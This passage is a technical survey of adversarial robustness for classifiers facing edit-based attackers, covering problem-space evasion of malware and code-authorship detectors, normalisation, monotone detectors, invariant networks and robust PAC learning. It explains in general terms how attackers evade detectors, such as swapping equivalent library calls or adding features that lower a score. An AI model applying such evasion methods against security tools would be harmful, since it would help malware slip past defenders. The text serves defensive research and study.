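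The proof needs k to be as large as nᵐ for m automata with at most n states each. For ten automata with ten states each, that is ten billion edits. So the theorem is about adversaries with practically unlimited edits, and a search with k = 5 may be much easier. The edit in the proof also changes the values assigned to the program's variables, which preserves behaviour only if nothing else in the program uses those values.

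### Robustness and robust accuracy

Wang and colleagues call f robust at x if f gives every input in the reachable set of x the same label as x. They define two quantities from this:

$$\text{robustness}=\Pr_{x}\big[\forall z:\; x\to^* z\Rightarrow f(z)=f(x)\big]$$

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(x)=y\ \text{ and }\ \forall z:\; x\to^* z\Rightarrow f(z)=f(x)\big]$$

Robustness requires only that the adversary cannot change the predicted label, while robust accuracy also requires that label to be correct. Robust accuracy equals one minus the robust risk, as Montasser and colleagues define it, because x belongs to its own reachable set.

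Suppose that two programmers, Ann and Ben, submit only the four programs in the chain, and that the list contains only the three edits that lead from p₀ to p₃. A classifier f attributes p₀ and p₁ to Ann, and p₂ and p₃ to Ben.

| Program | Share of submissions | Author | Label from f | Reachable set | Is f robust there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 40% | Ann | Ann | p₀, p₁, p₂, p₃ | No |
| p₁ | 20% | Ann | Ann | p₁, p₂, p₃ | No |
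| p₂ | 30% | Ben | Ben | p₂, p₃ | Yes |
| p₃ | 10% | Ann | Ben | p₃ | Yes |

The classifier labels p₀, p₁ and p₂ correctly, so its standard accuracy is 90%. It is robust at p₂ and p₃, so its robustness is 40%. It is both correct and robust only at p₂, so its robust accuracy is 30%.

These results depend on the adversary. With at most one edit, p₀ can only become p₁, which f also attributes to Ann, so robustness rises to 80% and robust accuracy to 70%. With two edits, p₀ can become p₂, and robustness and robust accuracy return to 40% and 30%. If the list also includes the three reverse edits, the adversary can turn any of the four programs into any other, and both measures fall to zero. A robustness percentage therefore means little without the list of edits and any limit on their number.

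Robust accuracy can't exceed either standard accuracy or robustness, and it can't fall below their sum minus one. In the example, f's robust accuracy is 30%, the lowest value that its standard accuracy and robustness allow. In experiments, researchers usually report the share of an attack algorithm's outputs that the classifier still labels correctly, which is at least as high as the true robust accuracy.

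### Three ways to count an error

An edited input z might count as an error because f changed its answer, or because f's answer differs from a correct label. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody found that the literature used three comparisons without always separating them. Here, c(x) denotes the correct label of x.

| Notion | The edited input z is an error if |
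|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(z) ≠ f(x) |
| Corrupted instance | f(z) ≠ c(x) |
| Error region | f(z) ≠ c(z) |

Wang and colleagues call a classifier f robust if edits don't change its prediction. Robust accuracy and robust risk use the corrupted-instance notion, in which the classifier must recover the original input's label from an altered version. Under the third notion, the adversary succeeds only by moving the input into the error region, which is the set of inputs that f mislabels.

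The second and third notions agree if edits never change the correct label, and all three agree if f also labels every original correctly. Both conditions can fail. The chain of synonyms that turned "a hard worker" into "a clumsy worker" changed the correct label from favourable to unfavourable. A perfect classifier would change its label too, which the first two notions count as an error. Its error-region risk is always zero. Diochnos and colleagues note that Tsipras and colleagues' argument that correctness and robustness can conflict depends on the corrupted-instance notion.

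Counting changed predictions can also overstate a classifier's robustness. Diochnos and colleagues study inputs that are strings of random bits, where the correct label is "yes" exactly when certain bits are all 1. Suppose only three bits matter, but f checks those three and 97 others, and answers "yes" only if all 100 are 1. To change f's answer on a typical input, an adversary must set every 0 among the 100 bits to 1, which takes about 50 changes on average. Making f wrong takes at most four changes, and setting the three relevant bits to 1 is usually enough, because the correct label becomes "yes" while f still answers "no". Find-S, a common learning algorithm, produces overlong conditions of this kind for many target rules.

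Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region notion as the default. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, agrees that confusion between the definitions has led to claims that only seem to contradict each other. But Liu prefers the corrupted-instance notion in practice, because testers usually don't have the correct label for an altered input, while they do have the original's label and can reuse it.

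For authorship, c(z) may not be well defined. In the example with Ann and Ben, p₂ is Ben's work if it is unaltered, but Ann's if she wrote p₀ and edited it into p₂, so no function of the text alone gives the correct author in both cases. Wang and colleagues point out a similar problem in feature space, where ransomware and a harmless file-compression program may have the same feature vector. The corrupted-instance notion avoids this problem because it uses the original's label.

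### Constraints on real objects

Pierazzi and colleagues define the adversary by what an attacker can do to a working object p, such as an app. The attacker applies a sequence of edits T to p, and the result, T(p), must meet four constraints.

1. Available transformations. The edits must come from a set 𝒯 of changes that the attacker can make automatically. Some attackers can only add code, for example, while others can also remove or rewrite it.
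2. Preserved semantics. T(p) and p must agree on a suite of tests Υ.
3. Plausibility. T(p) must pass a set of checks Π, usually made by people, that it looks like a genuine object of its kind. Edited source code should look as if a person wrote it.
4. Robustness to preprocessing. Λ is a set of operations that a defender might run before the classifier, such as removing code that never executes. Each operation A in Λ must leave the edited object as it is, so that A(T(p)) = T(p).

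The fourth constraint excludes attacks that rely on fragile details, like the choice between tabs and spaces, which a defender can easily standardise. It is stricter than it needs to be, because it also excludes an edited program that loses one redundant line in preprocessing but still gets the wrong label. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, replace robustness to preprocessing with "absent artifacts" and keep the other three constraints.

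Pierazzi and colleagues write Γ for the four constraints together. U(p) is the set of objects T(p) that meet Γ. If the original also meets Γ, as they assume in their main illustration, the adversary is relational. Any valid object made from a valid version of p is also a valid version of p, because agreement on the tests carries over from one step to the next and the other constraints apply only to the finished object. A pair in R can therefore represent a sequence of edits, so a program may be broken partway through as long as it works at the end.

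### From feature vectors to programs

The feature-space version of this adversary ignores the object and changes its vector v = φ(p) to v + δ. A set of feature-space constraints Ω limits δ. For software, Ω might allow some entries to rise but none to fall. The classifier computes a score sᵢ for each label i and chooses the label with the highest score. An attacker who wants the label t tries to make this margin as small as possible:

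$$m_t(v)=\max_{i\neq t}s_i(v)-s_t(v)$$

A negative margin means that the classifier chooses t. A feature-space attacker looks for a δ permitted by Ω that makes m_t(v + δ) negative, and a problem-space attacker looks for a valid sequence T that makes m_t(φ(T(p))) negative.

Suppose the attacker first finds a promising change δ* to the vector and then tries to carry it out on the program. The real program's vector will usually be

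$$\varphi(T(p))=v+\delta^*+\eta,$$

where η contains the side-effect features, the changes that the attacker had to make to keep the program valid. Take a detector that adds up weights and flags any program whose total is above zero. A malicious program has a total of 1.0, and adding a feature with weight −1.5 would bring it down to −0.5. If a working program with that feature also needs two others, with weights 0.4 and 0.3, the total is 0.2 and the detector still flags it.

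The side effects depend on both the program and the edit, so the same code can add different side-effect features to two programs. If δ* already gives the smallest margin that Ω permits, the side effects can't reduce it further.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two theorems about when success in one space implies success in the other. The first is a necessary condition: a problem-space attack exists only if a feature-space attack does. Suppose the classifier gives T(p) the label t for some valid sequence T, and let δ = φ(T(p)) − φ(p). The edited program's feature vector is v + δ, so the classifier gives that vector the label t. δ is therefore a successful feature-space attack, as long as Ω permits every feature change that a valid edit can cause.

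A successful feature-space attack does not always correspond to a working program. Suppose that a detector flags programs that open a network connection, and that no program can send data without opening one first. The detector may label a feature vector "harmless" if it includes the call for sending data but lacks the call for opening a connection. If the constraints Ω permit that vector, the feature-space attack succeeds, even though no working program has those features.

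The second theorem adds what is missing. A feature-space attack guarantees a problem-space attack if, for every δ that Ω permits, some valid sequence T gives

$$\varphi(T(p))=v+\delta.$$

In the proof, the feature-space attack provides a successful δ*. By assumption, some valid program has the vector v + δ*, so the classifier gives that program the label t. Pierazzi and colleagues build the sequence of edits feature by feature. If δ* changes q features and the attacker has, for each one, an edit that changes only that feature, then q edits are enough. Images meet this condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently, but software usually doesn't because an edit meant to change one feature also changes others.

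The second condition is much stronger than an attacker needs. An attack requires only one successful vector that belongs to a real program, even if most of the vectors that Ω permits belong to none, so many attacks on software succeed even though the condition fails. If the condition holds for only some features, the attacker can restrict the search to those features, and a defender can infer that they are the least safe to rely on.

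A test on feature vectors alone can make a detector look weaker than it is if Ω permits impossible vectors, or stronger if Ω leaves out a real edit. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), on attacks against intrusion detection in industrial networks, says that feature-space tests systematically overestimate attackers' success. *CaFA* (2025), on tabular data, likewise notes that feature-space attacks often break rules that real records must follow. Such overestimates matter because a defender who trains a detector to withstand impossible programs may make it ignore useful features for no benefit.

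Under the first theorem, a defender can avoid overrating a detector by choosing a permissive Ω. If the detector correctly labels every vector that Ω permits, no real edit covered by Ω can succeed, and the defender doesn't have to construct an edited program to show this. A successful attack on vectors proves much less, and someone has to produce a working program to confirm it. This is laborious because, according to *CaFA*, no general technique for problem-space attacks works across domains, and researchers keep designing new techniques even for closely related kinds of data.

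### Does the defender know the edits?

To make Ω or R broad enough, a defender must know roughly what the adversary can do. Wang and colleagues assume that the defender and the adversary both know R. They compare R to the limit ε for images and argue that nobody can formally evaluate a defence against an unknown set of edits. That is a good reason to state R in a theorem, but the assumption may not hold for a real attacker. It is cautious to assume that the adversary knows everything about the classifier, since most attackers know less, but not to assume that the defender knows every edit, because the model doesn't cover an attacker who finds another one.

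Wang and colleagues tested a defence against edits it did not cover. Their authorship classifier, a recurrent neural network, first rewrote each program into a standard form that undid 35 kinds of edit. When the attacker knew about this defence but used only those 35 kinds, the classifier identified the right programmer out of 204 candidates 71.2% of the time. The classifier's accuracy fell to 49.9% when the attacker could use all 42 kinds from the attack by Quiring and colleagues. The accuracy of a second defended classifier, made of decision trees, fell from 70.5% to 37.3%. Most of these attacks relied on the seven kinds of edit that the defence did not cover.

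The seven edits are also unusually powerful. They include imitating another programmer's choice of names, and they reduced the accuracy of an undefended neural network from 21.1% to 0.9%. This drop of about 20 percentage points is nearly the same as the defended network's, though the undefended network's accuracy could hardly have fallen further. So the defence kept much of its value when its list was incomplete, at least against this search algorithm. Its guarantee no longer held, because the theory does not cover programs outside the reachable set.

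For language models, it may be impossible to list every allowed attack. *Position* (2025), a paper on adversarial research into these models, observes that researchers almost always leave the set of attacks unbounded, since any input might cause harmful output. They also lack a common standard for which changes to a prompt count as valid. For example, asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence may produce harmful output, but it hardly reveals a new weakness. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) studies the case where a perturbation map exists but the learner has no description of it. Wang and colleagues used expert knowledge to compile their groups of interchangeable Windows calls, and they leave the automatic discovery of semantics-preserving edits to future work.

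## When a classifier is robust to all allowed edits

A relational adversary can chain any number of edits together, so an input's reachable set may be infinite and nobody can test a classifier on all of it. Wang and colleagues reduce the problem to single edits. According to their Proposition 1, a classifier f is robust at every input exactly when

$$x\to z\;\Rightarrow\;f(x)=f(z)\qquad\text{for all inputs }x\text{ and }z,$$

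which means that no single allowed edit changes the prediction.

The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose that f is robust everywhere and that one edit turns x into z. Then z is in the reachable set of x, so f(z) = f(x). Conversely, suppose that no single edit changes the prediction, and take any z in the reachable set of x. Some chain of edits x = z₀ → z₁ → ⋯ → z_k = z leads from x to z, and no step changes the prediction, so

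$$f(x)=f(z_0)=f(z_1)=\cdots=f(z_k)=f(z).$$

The condition has to hold for edits to every input, including inputs that have already been edited. In the example with Ann and Ben, testing only single edits to p₀ would not reveal the failure, because f changes its output only after the second edit.

There are usually far too many inputs to check the condition edit by edit. The condition is more useful as a design rule. Researchers have found ways to build classifiers that meet it, or a weaker version of it, regardless of the training data.

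### One label for all linked inputs

A classifier that is robust everywhere must give an input the same label before and after any allowed edit, even if the edit can't be reversed. So if x can become either z₁ or z₂, all three must have the same label, even if z₁ and z₂ can't be turned into each other. The same holds for two inputs that can both become a third. Call two inputs linked if a path of edits connects them, regardless of each edit's direction. A classifier is robust everywhere exactly when it gives any two linked inputs the same label.

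A set of linked inputs can be much larger than an equivalence group, in which every input can be edited into every other. If the list of allowed edits contains only the three that lead from p₀ to p₃, each of the four programs is an equivalence group by itself. But all four are linked, so a classifier that is robust everywhere must assign them all to the same author.

If an adversary can add any library call but remove none, it can turn every feature vector into the all-ones vector. All vectors are therefore linked, and only a constant classifier is robust everywhere. Rice's theorem implies the same for the set of all behaviour-preserving edits, but here one simple kind of edit is enough.

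A robustness of 100% is slightly weaker than robustness everywhere, because the percentage is an average over inputs that occur. It requires only that no edit changes the prediction on any program the adversary can reach from one that occurs. If people only ever submitted p₂ and p₃, the classifier f in the example would have a robustness of 100%, because the one edit that changes its answer turns p₁ into p₂, and nobody would submit p₁ or be able to produce it. The guarantee would no longer hold if someone submitted p₁. This distinction doesn't matter for additions, because every vector that occurs can still become the vector of ones.

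### Normalising the input first

Wang and colleagues propose a defence called normalise-and-predict, in which a normaliser N converts each input x to a standard version, its normal form N(x), before classification. The learning algorithm trains a classifier f on the pairs (N(x), y) instead of (x, y), and the finished system gives x the label f(N(x)). The idea is old in computer security, where programs standardise file names before comparing them and intrusion detectors have normalised network traffic since the early 2000s.

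Let S_N(x) be the set of inputs that have the same normal form as x. If it contains the whole reachable set of x, the system is robust at x, because for every reachable z

$$N(z)=N(x)\;\Rightarrow\; f(N(z))=f(N(x)).$$

This argument holds for any f, including a neural network or a set of decision trees, however well or badly trained. An attacker gains nothing from knowing everything about the system, a guarantee that adversarial training does not provide.

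By Proposition 1, the system is robust on every input, for any f, if N(x) = N(z) whenever one edit turns x into z. A normaliser that sent every input to the same normal form would meet this condition, but the system would then give every input the same label. Wang and colleagues therefore merge only inputs that the adversary can turn into one another. Their normaliser maps all the inputs in an equivalence group to one member of that group.

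The guarantee then does not hold for one-way edits. If x can become z but z can't become x, they belong to different groups and have different normal forms, so f can label them differently. With only the three one-way edits, this normaliser would leave p₀, p₁, p₂ and p₃ unchanged and protect none of them. If the reverse edits were also allowed, it would send all four to the same program.

One could merge inputs linked by one-way edits as well, but for added library calls that would merge everything. Wang and colleagues give a case from code injection, in which an attacker inserts code into an unfinished function. The same function can become two programs with quite different purposes, which usually ought to have different labels. For such edits, they combine normalising with adversarial training:

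$$\min_{f}\;\max_{A}\sum_{(x,y)} L\big(f,\,A(N(x)),\,y\big)$$

Here A is an attack that edits the normalised training examples to raise the loss. The combined system is still guaranteed to be robust within each equivalence group, and the attack no longer tries variants that the normaliser would remove. The system's robustness to one-way edits depends entirely on the training.

### When equivalent programs have different normal forms

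For source code, Wang and colleagues compute a program's normal form by editing it repeatedly. They count 16 features of the program's text, including for-loops, C-style input and output commands and uses of "true" and "false", and add up the counts. The normaliser applies edits that lower the total until no such edit is left. For example, it turns for-loops into while-loops and splits if-statements so that each tests a single condition. Considering only the three edits in the chain, all four programs have the normal form p₂. The normaliser reaches p₂ from p₀ by changing the loop and the printing command, and from p₃ by changing "false" and "true" back to 0 and 1.

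They describe every normalising edit as reversible by another edit on the adversary's list, which would keep the normal form in the same equivalence group as the original program. Their table of edits doesn't fully support this, because it includes changing "float" to "double" and deleting functions that are never called, but no edits that reverse these. This doesn't reduce robustness, since the original and the edited program still share a normal form, but the normaliser also merges some programs from different equivalence groups.

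A more serious problem arises if two equivalent programs end in different normal forms. Two conditions from term rewriting, the study of rules for replacing one expression with another, together rule this out.

The first, termination, means that no sequence of rewrites goes on forever. TU Dresden's *Term Rewriting Systems* (2014) gives the rule u + v → v + u as a counterexample, because it can turn X + Y into Y + X and back again endlessly. The normaliser for source code terminates because each edit lowers the total by 1 and the total can't fall below zero. A program with a total of 12 therefore needs at most 12 edits.

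Confluence means that if an expression can be rewritten in two different ways, both results can be rewritten to the same expression. An expression x therefore has at most one normal form. If n₁ and n₂ are both normal forms of x, they can both be rewritten to some common expression. Since no rule applies to a normal form, each can reach only itself, so n₁ and n₂ are the same.

Suppose the rules terminate and are confluent, and each of the adversary's edits applies one of these rules forwards or backwards. If a rule turns x into z, then the normal form of z is also a normal form of x, and x has only one, so N(x) = N(z). The same argument with x and z exchanged covers backward edits. By Proposition 1, the system is therefore robust everywhere.

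Termination alone is not enough. Consider two rules modelled on entries in the list that Wang and colleagues used. One turns for-loops into while-loops, and the other moves the declaration of a loop's counter into the for-statement. A program contains the loop

`int i; for (i = 0; i < n; i++)`

If the normaliser moves the declaration first and then converts the loop, the result begins `int i = 0; while (i < n)`. If it converts the loop first, the result begins `int i; i = 0; while (i < n)`, and the declaration rule no longer applies because no for-statement is left. The two versions behave identically, but neither rule can change them further, and f may label them differently.

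Applying the rules in a fixed order doesn't help. Suppose the normaliser always moves declarations first. An adversary can convert the loop before submitting the program, which leaves the normaliser nothing to change, so f receives the second version. Without the adversary's edit, f would have received the first version.

A computer can check whether a finite, terminating set of rules is confluent. Lecture notes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics show that it only needs to examine critical pairs, the pairs of results that arise when two rules apply to overlapping parts of one expression. The computer rewrites both members of each pair until no rule applies, then compares the results. In the loop example they differ, and a third rule that turns `int i; i = 0;` into `int i = 0;` would fix this. The theorem covers rules that replace one pattern with another, but edits to C++ also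 have conditions about the rest of the program, such as whether later code uses the counter, so checking them would take more work.

Wang and colleagues limit the number of normalising steps but don't prove confluence, and they call the result an approximate normal form. Their experiment suggests that the approximation reduces robustness. The normalised neural network was 78.7% accurate on unedited programs but 71.2% accurate under the attack limited to edits that the normaliser was supposed to undo. Exact normalisation would have made the two figures equal.

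### Merging equivalent features

Normalising is simpler in the malware detector, where the adversary swaps equivalent library calls. Wang and colleagues replace the separate features for each group of equivalent calls with a single feature, which is 1 if the program uses any call in the group. Swapping one call for another in the same group leaves this feature unchanged, and no rewriting is needed.

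They found the groups mainly through Windows naming conventions. Some functions, such as the memory-copying function "memcpy", appear in several libraries. Many have an extended version whose name ends in "Ex" or a secure version whose name ends in "_s". Others have two versions for different kinds of text characters. About 500 of the groups contain more than two calls, and the largest contains 23.

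Merging features can also make accurate classification possible for a simpler kind of model. Wang and colleagues show this with inputs of five bits, x₁, x₁′, x₂, x₃ and x₄. The bits x₁ and x₁′ are equivalent: the adversary may change them in any way that leaves at least one of them on, if either was on to begin with. If both are off, they stay off. The correct label is 1 if at least one of these conditions holds, and 0 otherwise:

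- x₂ and x₃ are both on.
- x₂ is on, and so is x₁ or x₁′.
- x₃ and x₄ are on, and so is x₁ or x₁′.

A linear classifier gives each bit a weight, adds up the weights of the bits that are on, adds a constant b (the bias), and answers 1 if the total is positive. To label all 32 inputs correctly, its weights would have to satisfy these four inequalities, among others:

| Bits that are on | Correct label | Required inequality |
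|---|---|---|
| x₁′, x₂ | 1 | w₁′ + w₂ + b > 0 |
| x₂, x₄ | 0 | w₂ + w₄ + b ≤ 0 |
| x₁, x₃, x₄ | 1 | w₁ + w₃ + w₄ + b > 0 |
| x₁, x₁′, x₃ | 0 | w₁ + w₁′ + w₃ + b ≤ 0 |

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives w₁′ > w₄. Subtracting the fourth from the third gives w₄ > w₁′. These can't both be true, so no linear classifier labels every input correctly, even without an adversary. This happens because x₁ and x₁′ carry the same information, but a linear classifier counts it twice when both are on.

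A robust linear classifier exists for the raw bits, but it makes mistakes. For example, one such classifier ignores x₁ and x₁′ and answers 1 if x₂ is on, or if x₃ and x₄ are both on. The adversary cannot change its answers, and it gets 29 of the 32 inputs right.

Now merge the two bits into a single bit u, which is on if either of them is. Wang and colleagues use weights of 0.4 for u, 0.7 for x₂, 0.5 for x₃ and 0.2 for x₄, with a bias of −1. The score is

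$$0.4u+0.7x_2+0.5x_3+0.2x_4-1.$$

| Bits that are on | Score | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| x₂, x₃ | 0.2 | 1 |
| u, x₂ | 0.1 | 1 |
| u, x₃, x₄ | 0.1 | 1 |
| u, x₃ | −0.1 | 0 |
| x₂, x₄ | −0.1 | 0 |
| x₃, x₄ | −0.3 | 0 |
| u, x₄ | −0.4 | 0 |

These seven rows are enough to check all 16 combinations. Turning on another bit never lowers the score, and every other combination with label 1 adds bits to one of the first three rows. Every other combination with label 0 leaves out bits from one of the last four. The classifier is therefore always right, and exchanging x₁ and x₁′ never changes its output. A larger neural network could learn to combine the two bits, but ordinary training wouldn't guarantee that it did so for every input.

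### Monotone classifiers

The merged classifier has no negative weights, so an adversary can't lower its score by adding features. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, turned this property into a defence. Write x ≤ x′ if every feature of x′ is at least as large as the same feature of x, and let f(x) = 1 mean that the detector flags x as malicious. The detector is monotone if

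$$x\le x'\;\Rightarrow\;f(x)\le f(x').$$

If the detector flags a program and the adversary can only increase the program's feature values, the detector will still flag the program after any number of edits.

This is weaker than the condition in Proposition 1, because it allows a label to change from harmless to malicious. A harmless program may be flagged after its developer adds a library that malware often uses. If the adversary can add any library call, a monotone detector that isn't constant must flag the vector of ones. Adding calls can turn every program it labels harmless into that vector, so the detector is not robust at any of them. If it flags 10% of programs, its robustness is 10% by the definition used for relational adversaries, even though adding calls can never change the label of flagged malware to harmless.

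Incer and colleagues accept this because attackers want malware to pass as harmless and have less reason to get harmless programs flagged. Under the weaker condition, a classifier also no longer has to be constant to withstand additions.

Several kinds of model can be made monotone. A linear classifier only needs weights that are zero or positive, so an attacker can't use a negative weight, like the −1.5 in the earlier example, to lower a malicious program's total. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) applied the same restriction to neural networks. Incer and colleagues used decision trees whose training algorithm limits the predictions on each side of a split, so that a higher feature value never leads to a lower score. All of these models are somewhat less accurate because the presence of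 a feature that suggests a program is harmless can't lower its score.

The choice of features must also account for what the adversary can change. Incer and colleagues kept features that an attacker can't easily change, or can easily change in only one direction. They dropped those that are easy to change in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. They reversed features where necessary. For example, the signature feature is 1 if a program's digital signature is missing, because removing a signature is easy but obtaining one from a trusted company is hard. They also merged features that attackers can swap for one another. Malware authors often use packers, which hide a program's contents, and can easily switch between them, so a single feature records whether a program uses any packer.

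Proportions are unsuitable as features even if attackers can only add material. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, give the example of a feature that records each character's share of a program's readable text. An attacker who can't remove any text can still lower one character's share by adding other characters.

Gimenez and colleagues also show how merging and monotonicity fit together. Suppose that a detector counts library calls and an attacker can replace the Windows call CreateFile with CreateFileEx. The swap lowers one count by 1 and raises the other by 1, but leaves their sum unchanged. Their detector, ERDALT, multiplies the feature vector by a matrix M before passing it to a monotone classifier. If the edits in a chain change the feature vector by δ₁, …, δ_k, the classifier's input changes by

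$$M\delta_1+M\delta_2+\cdots+M\delta_k.$$

If Mδ has no negative entries for any allowed change δ, the sum of these vectors has none either, so the score can't fall. If the attacker can also make the reverse swap, −Mδ can't have negative entries either, so Mδ must be 0. Reversible edits therefore force the detector to ignore the difference between the two calls, just as a normaliser would. The guarantee requires that the set of possible changes be finite and fully known during training, but ERDALT learns M from examples of attacks, so Gimenez and colleagues call it only empirically robust.

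They also state a converse, that any detector robust in this one-directional sense is monotone after a suitable change of features. This holds because the detector's own answer can serve as the only feature. Allowed edits never change that feature from 1 to 0, and the detector flags a program exactly when the feature is 1. Their proof instead ranks programs by score, which needs the slightly stronger assumption that edits never lower the score. Monotone detectors are therefore as general as robust detectors can be, but the result doesn't help in finding good features.

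Most monotone detectors have a fixed list of features, so a feature that first appears after training adds no evidence. This is a serious limitation for Android apps. In the dataset used in *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026), 85% of the distinct features in the test period never occurred in the training year. The paper's detector, MalSets, converts the text of each feature, such as the name of a permission, into a vector, so it can process names it has never seen. For each coordinate, it takes the largest value among the app's features, then adds up these maxima with non-negative weights.

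Suppose an app has two features with vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.6). The maxima are (0.9, 0.6). If an attacker adds a feature with vector (0.3, 0.2), the maxima stay the same. If the attacker adds one with vector (0.1, 0.8), the maxima rise to (0.9, 0.8). The score cannot fall in either case. But in an ordinary network that sums the vectors, negative entries from added features can cancel the evidence of malware.

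All these guarantees assume that the attacker cannot remove features, and Herzog and colleagues explicitly exclude removal and obfuscation. The assumption about signatures may also fail, because malware authors can obtain trusted certificates. Microsoft, which began using monotone models in its antivirus service in late 2018, describes some who did so by impersonating registered businesses. Incer and colleagues counted only signatures from well-known companies, which are harder to obtain, while Microsoft's monotone models ignore certificates.

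A monotone detector can also work alongside an ordinary one. Incer and colleagues tested a combination that flags a program if either detector does. If the monotone detector flags a piece of malware, adding features to it can't get it past the combination. The ordinary detector catches some more malware, but without this guarantee. Microsoft also runs monotone and ordinary models together, but uses another model to combine their results. The guarantee may not hold there, because a fall in the ordinary models' scores might outweigh the monotone model's score.

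### Networks that ignore harmless reorderings

In *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics*, Pei, Li and colleagues (2023) build robustness into the structure of a neural network. They give the example "x = 2; y = 4", where swapping the two statements doesn't change what the code does. They treat such reorderings as a mathematical group. This means that the group includes an edit that does nothing, that combining any two edits gives another edit in the group, and that every edit can be undone by an edit in the group. So if edits can turn one program into another, they can also turn it back, and the problem of one-way edits doesn't arise.

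A classifier f is invariant to a group if f(g(c)) = f(c) for every program c and every edit g in the group. This is the condition in Proposition 1. Pei and colleagues meet it in two stages. The first stage, r, computes one vector for each instruction. It is equivariant, which means that if the instructions change places, their vectors change places in the same way and are otherwise unaffected. The second stage, p, can simply average the vectors, since an average doesn't depend on their order. Together they give

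$$p(r(g(c)))=p(g(r(c)))=p(r(c)).$$

The network must ignore harmless reorderings of instructions, but not reorderings that change what the program does. Its first stage uses self-attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different parts of its input. Without information about position, self-attention is equivariant to every reordering, so the network would give "x = 2; y = x" and "y = x; x = 2" the same label, although the two can behave differently. Pei and colleagues therefore add distances from the program dependence graph, which has a node for each instruction and an arrow wherever one instruction depends on another. These distances don't change when independent instructions swap places.

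The proof covers automorphisms of the graph, which are rearrangements of its nodes that leave the pattern of arrows the same. Swapping "x = 2" and "y = 4" is an automorphism if the program contains nothing else. If a third statement is "z = x + 1", the swap is still harmless, but it isn't an automorphism because z depends on x and not on y. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this swap, although the network should still give the same answer because the distances between the statements are the same. The analysis that builds the graph also misses some harmless reorderings, because it treats any two statements that access memory as dependent.

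A normaliser could achieve much the same by putting independent statements in alphabetical order, although the invariant network does not require a preferred order. The normaliser would have to swap two statements only when they were in the wrong order. Otherwise it could keep swapping them forever, just as a rule that turns X + Y into Y + X can be applied again to its own output.

Pei and colleagues point out that their approach extends to other edits that form a group, such as renaming variables. Changing "a + 1" to "1 + a" also qualifies if a is a number, but not if the plus sign joins pieces of text. Inserting and deleting code don't form a group, because deletion loses information. Handling them would require a semigroup, a looser structure whose edits need not be reversible. Attacks on malware detectors rely heavily on inserted code, so the approach doesn't yet cover those attacks.

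## When a robust classifier can be learned from data

A class of classifiers may contain a robust one that no learning algorithm can find. Normalised and monotone classifiers are robust by design, but most classifiers must learn robustness from examples. These examples are unaltered, but the trained classifier must also handle every altered version of an input that an adversary can produce. Learning theorists therefore study how many examples and how much computation robust learning needs. In 2026 they showed that, in the worst case, it needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. However, it can need far more computation.

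### Learning a class of classifiers

The standard framework is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". The learner, an algorithm, works with a known class H of classifiers, such as all linear classifiers over a fixed list of library calls. It receives m labelled examples, drawn independently from the data distribution D, and returns a classifier f. It succeeds if

$$R_U(f;D)\;\le\;\min_{h\in H}R_U(h;D)+\varepsilon .$$

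R_U is the robust risk, the probability that an input has at least one replacement that the classifier gets wrong. The learner must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever D is. Here ε is the extra error the user will tolerate, and δ is the chance of failing because of an unlucky sample. (Work on perturbations uses ε for the limit on a change and δ for the change itself.) In the realisable case, some classifier in H has a robust risk of zero. The agnostic case drops that assumption.

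The number of examples needed depends on how rich H is. The usual measure is the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. For example, H might contain one rule for each number t, which flags programs with more than t library calls. Some rules flag a given program and others don't, but no rule flags a program with 10 calls without also flagging one with 50, so d = 1. Linear classifiers over n features have d = n + 1. In ordinary learning, H is learnable exactly when d is finite, and the learner can choose the classifier in H that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples.

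Robust empirical risk minimisation applies the same recipe to adversaries. The learner chooses the member of H that is wrong about some replacement for as few training examples as possible:

$$\min_{h\in H}\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\sup_{z\in U(x_i)}\mathbb 1[h(z)\neq y_i].$$

This is an idealised form of adversarial training, in which the attack always finds a damaging replacement if there is one and the training always finds the best classifier in H, neither of which is guaranteed in practice.

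### When the learner has to leave the class

Even the idealised method can fail. A proper learner must return a member of H, while an improper learner may return any classifier, such as a majority vote among several members of H. Proper learners are good enough for ordinary learning, but Montasser and colleagues found a class with a VC dimension of 1 that no proper learner can robustly learn, however many examples it receives.

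The construction starts with 3m inputs, all with the correct label +1, whose sets of replacements don't overlap. The class has one classifier for each choice of m of these inputs. That classifier labels one replacement of each chosen input −1 and everything else +1, and no two classifiers label the same replacement −1. The VC dimension of the class is at most 1, because no two points can receive all four combinations of labels. If one classifier labels both points −1, every other classifier labels both +1. Otherwise, no classifier labels both −1.

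Pick one classifier as the target, and let D draw evenly from the 2m inputs on which it has no weak spot, so that its robust risk is zero. A proper learner given m examples sees at most m of these inputs. It must return a classifier with m weak spots, and it does best to place them all on unseen inputs. At least 2m inputs are unseen, and D can produce at least half of them, but the examples don't reveal which. On average over the possible targets, at least m/2 of the weak spots land on inputs that D can produce, so the learner's robust risk averages at least 1/4. For some target, the risk therefore exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Montasser and colleagues then join infinitely many such classes, one for each m, so that no sample size is enough for a proper learner.

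An improper learner can solve this example by answering +1 to every input, which is always correct here. That classifier is outside the class, because every classifier in the class can be fooled on some inputs.

Normalising also takes the learner outside the class, and for reversible edits it removes the difficulty. Suppose a normaliser N maps all versions of an input to one of them. The classifiers h(N(x)), with h in H, have a VC dimension of at most d. The adversary cannot change their predictions, so their robust risk equals their ordinary error, and the best of them does at least as well as the best robust classifier in H. Ordinary learning theory then applies directly. One-way edits, approximate normalisers and norm-bounded perturbations need a more general theory.

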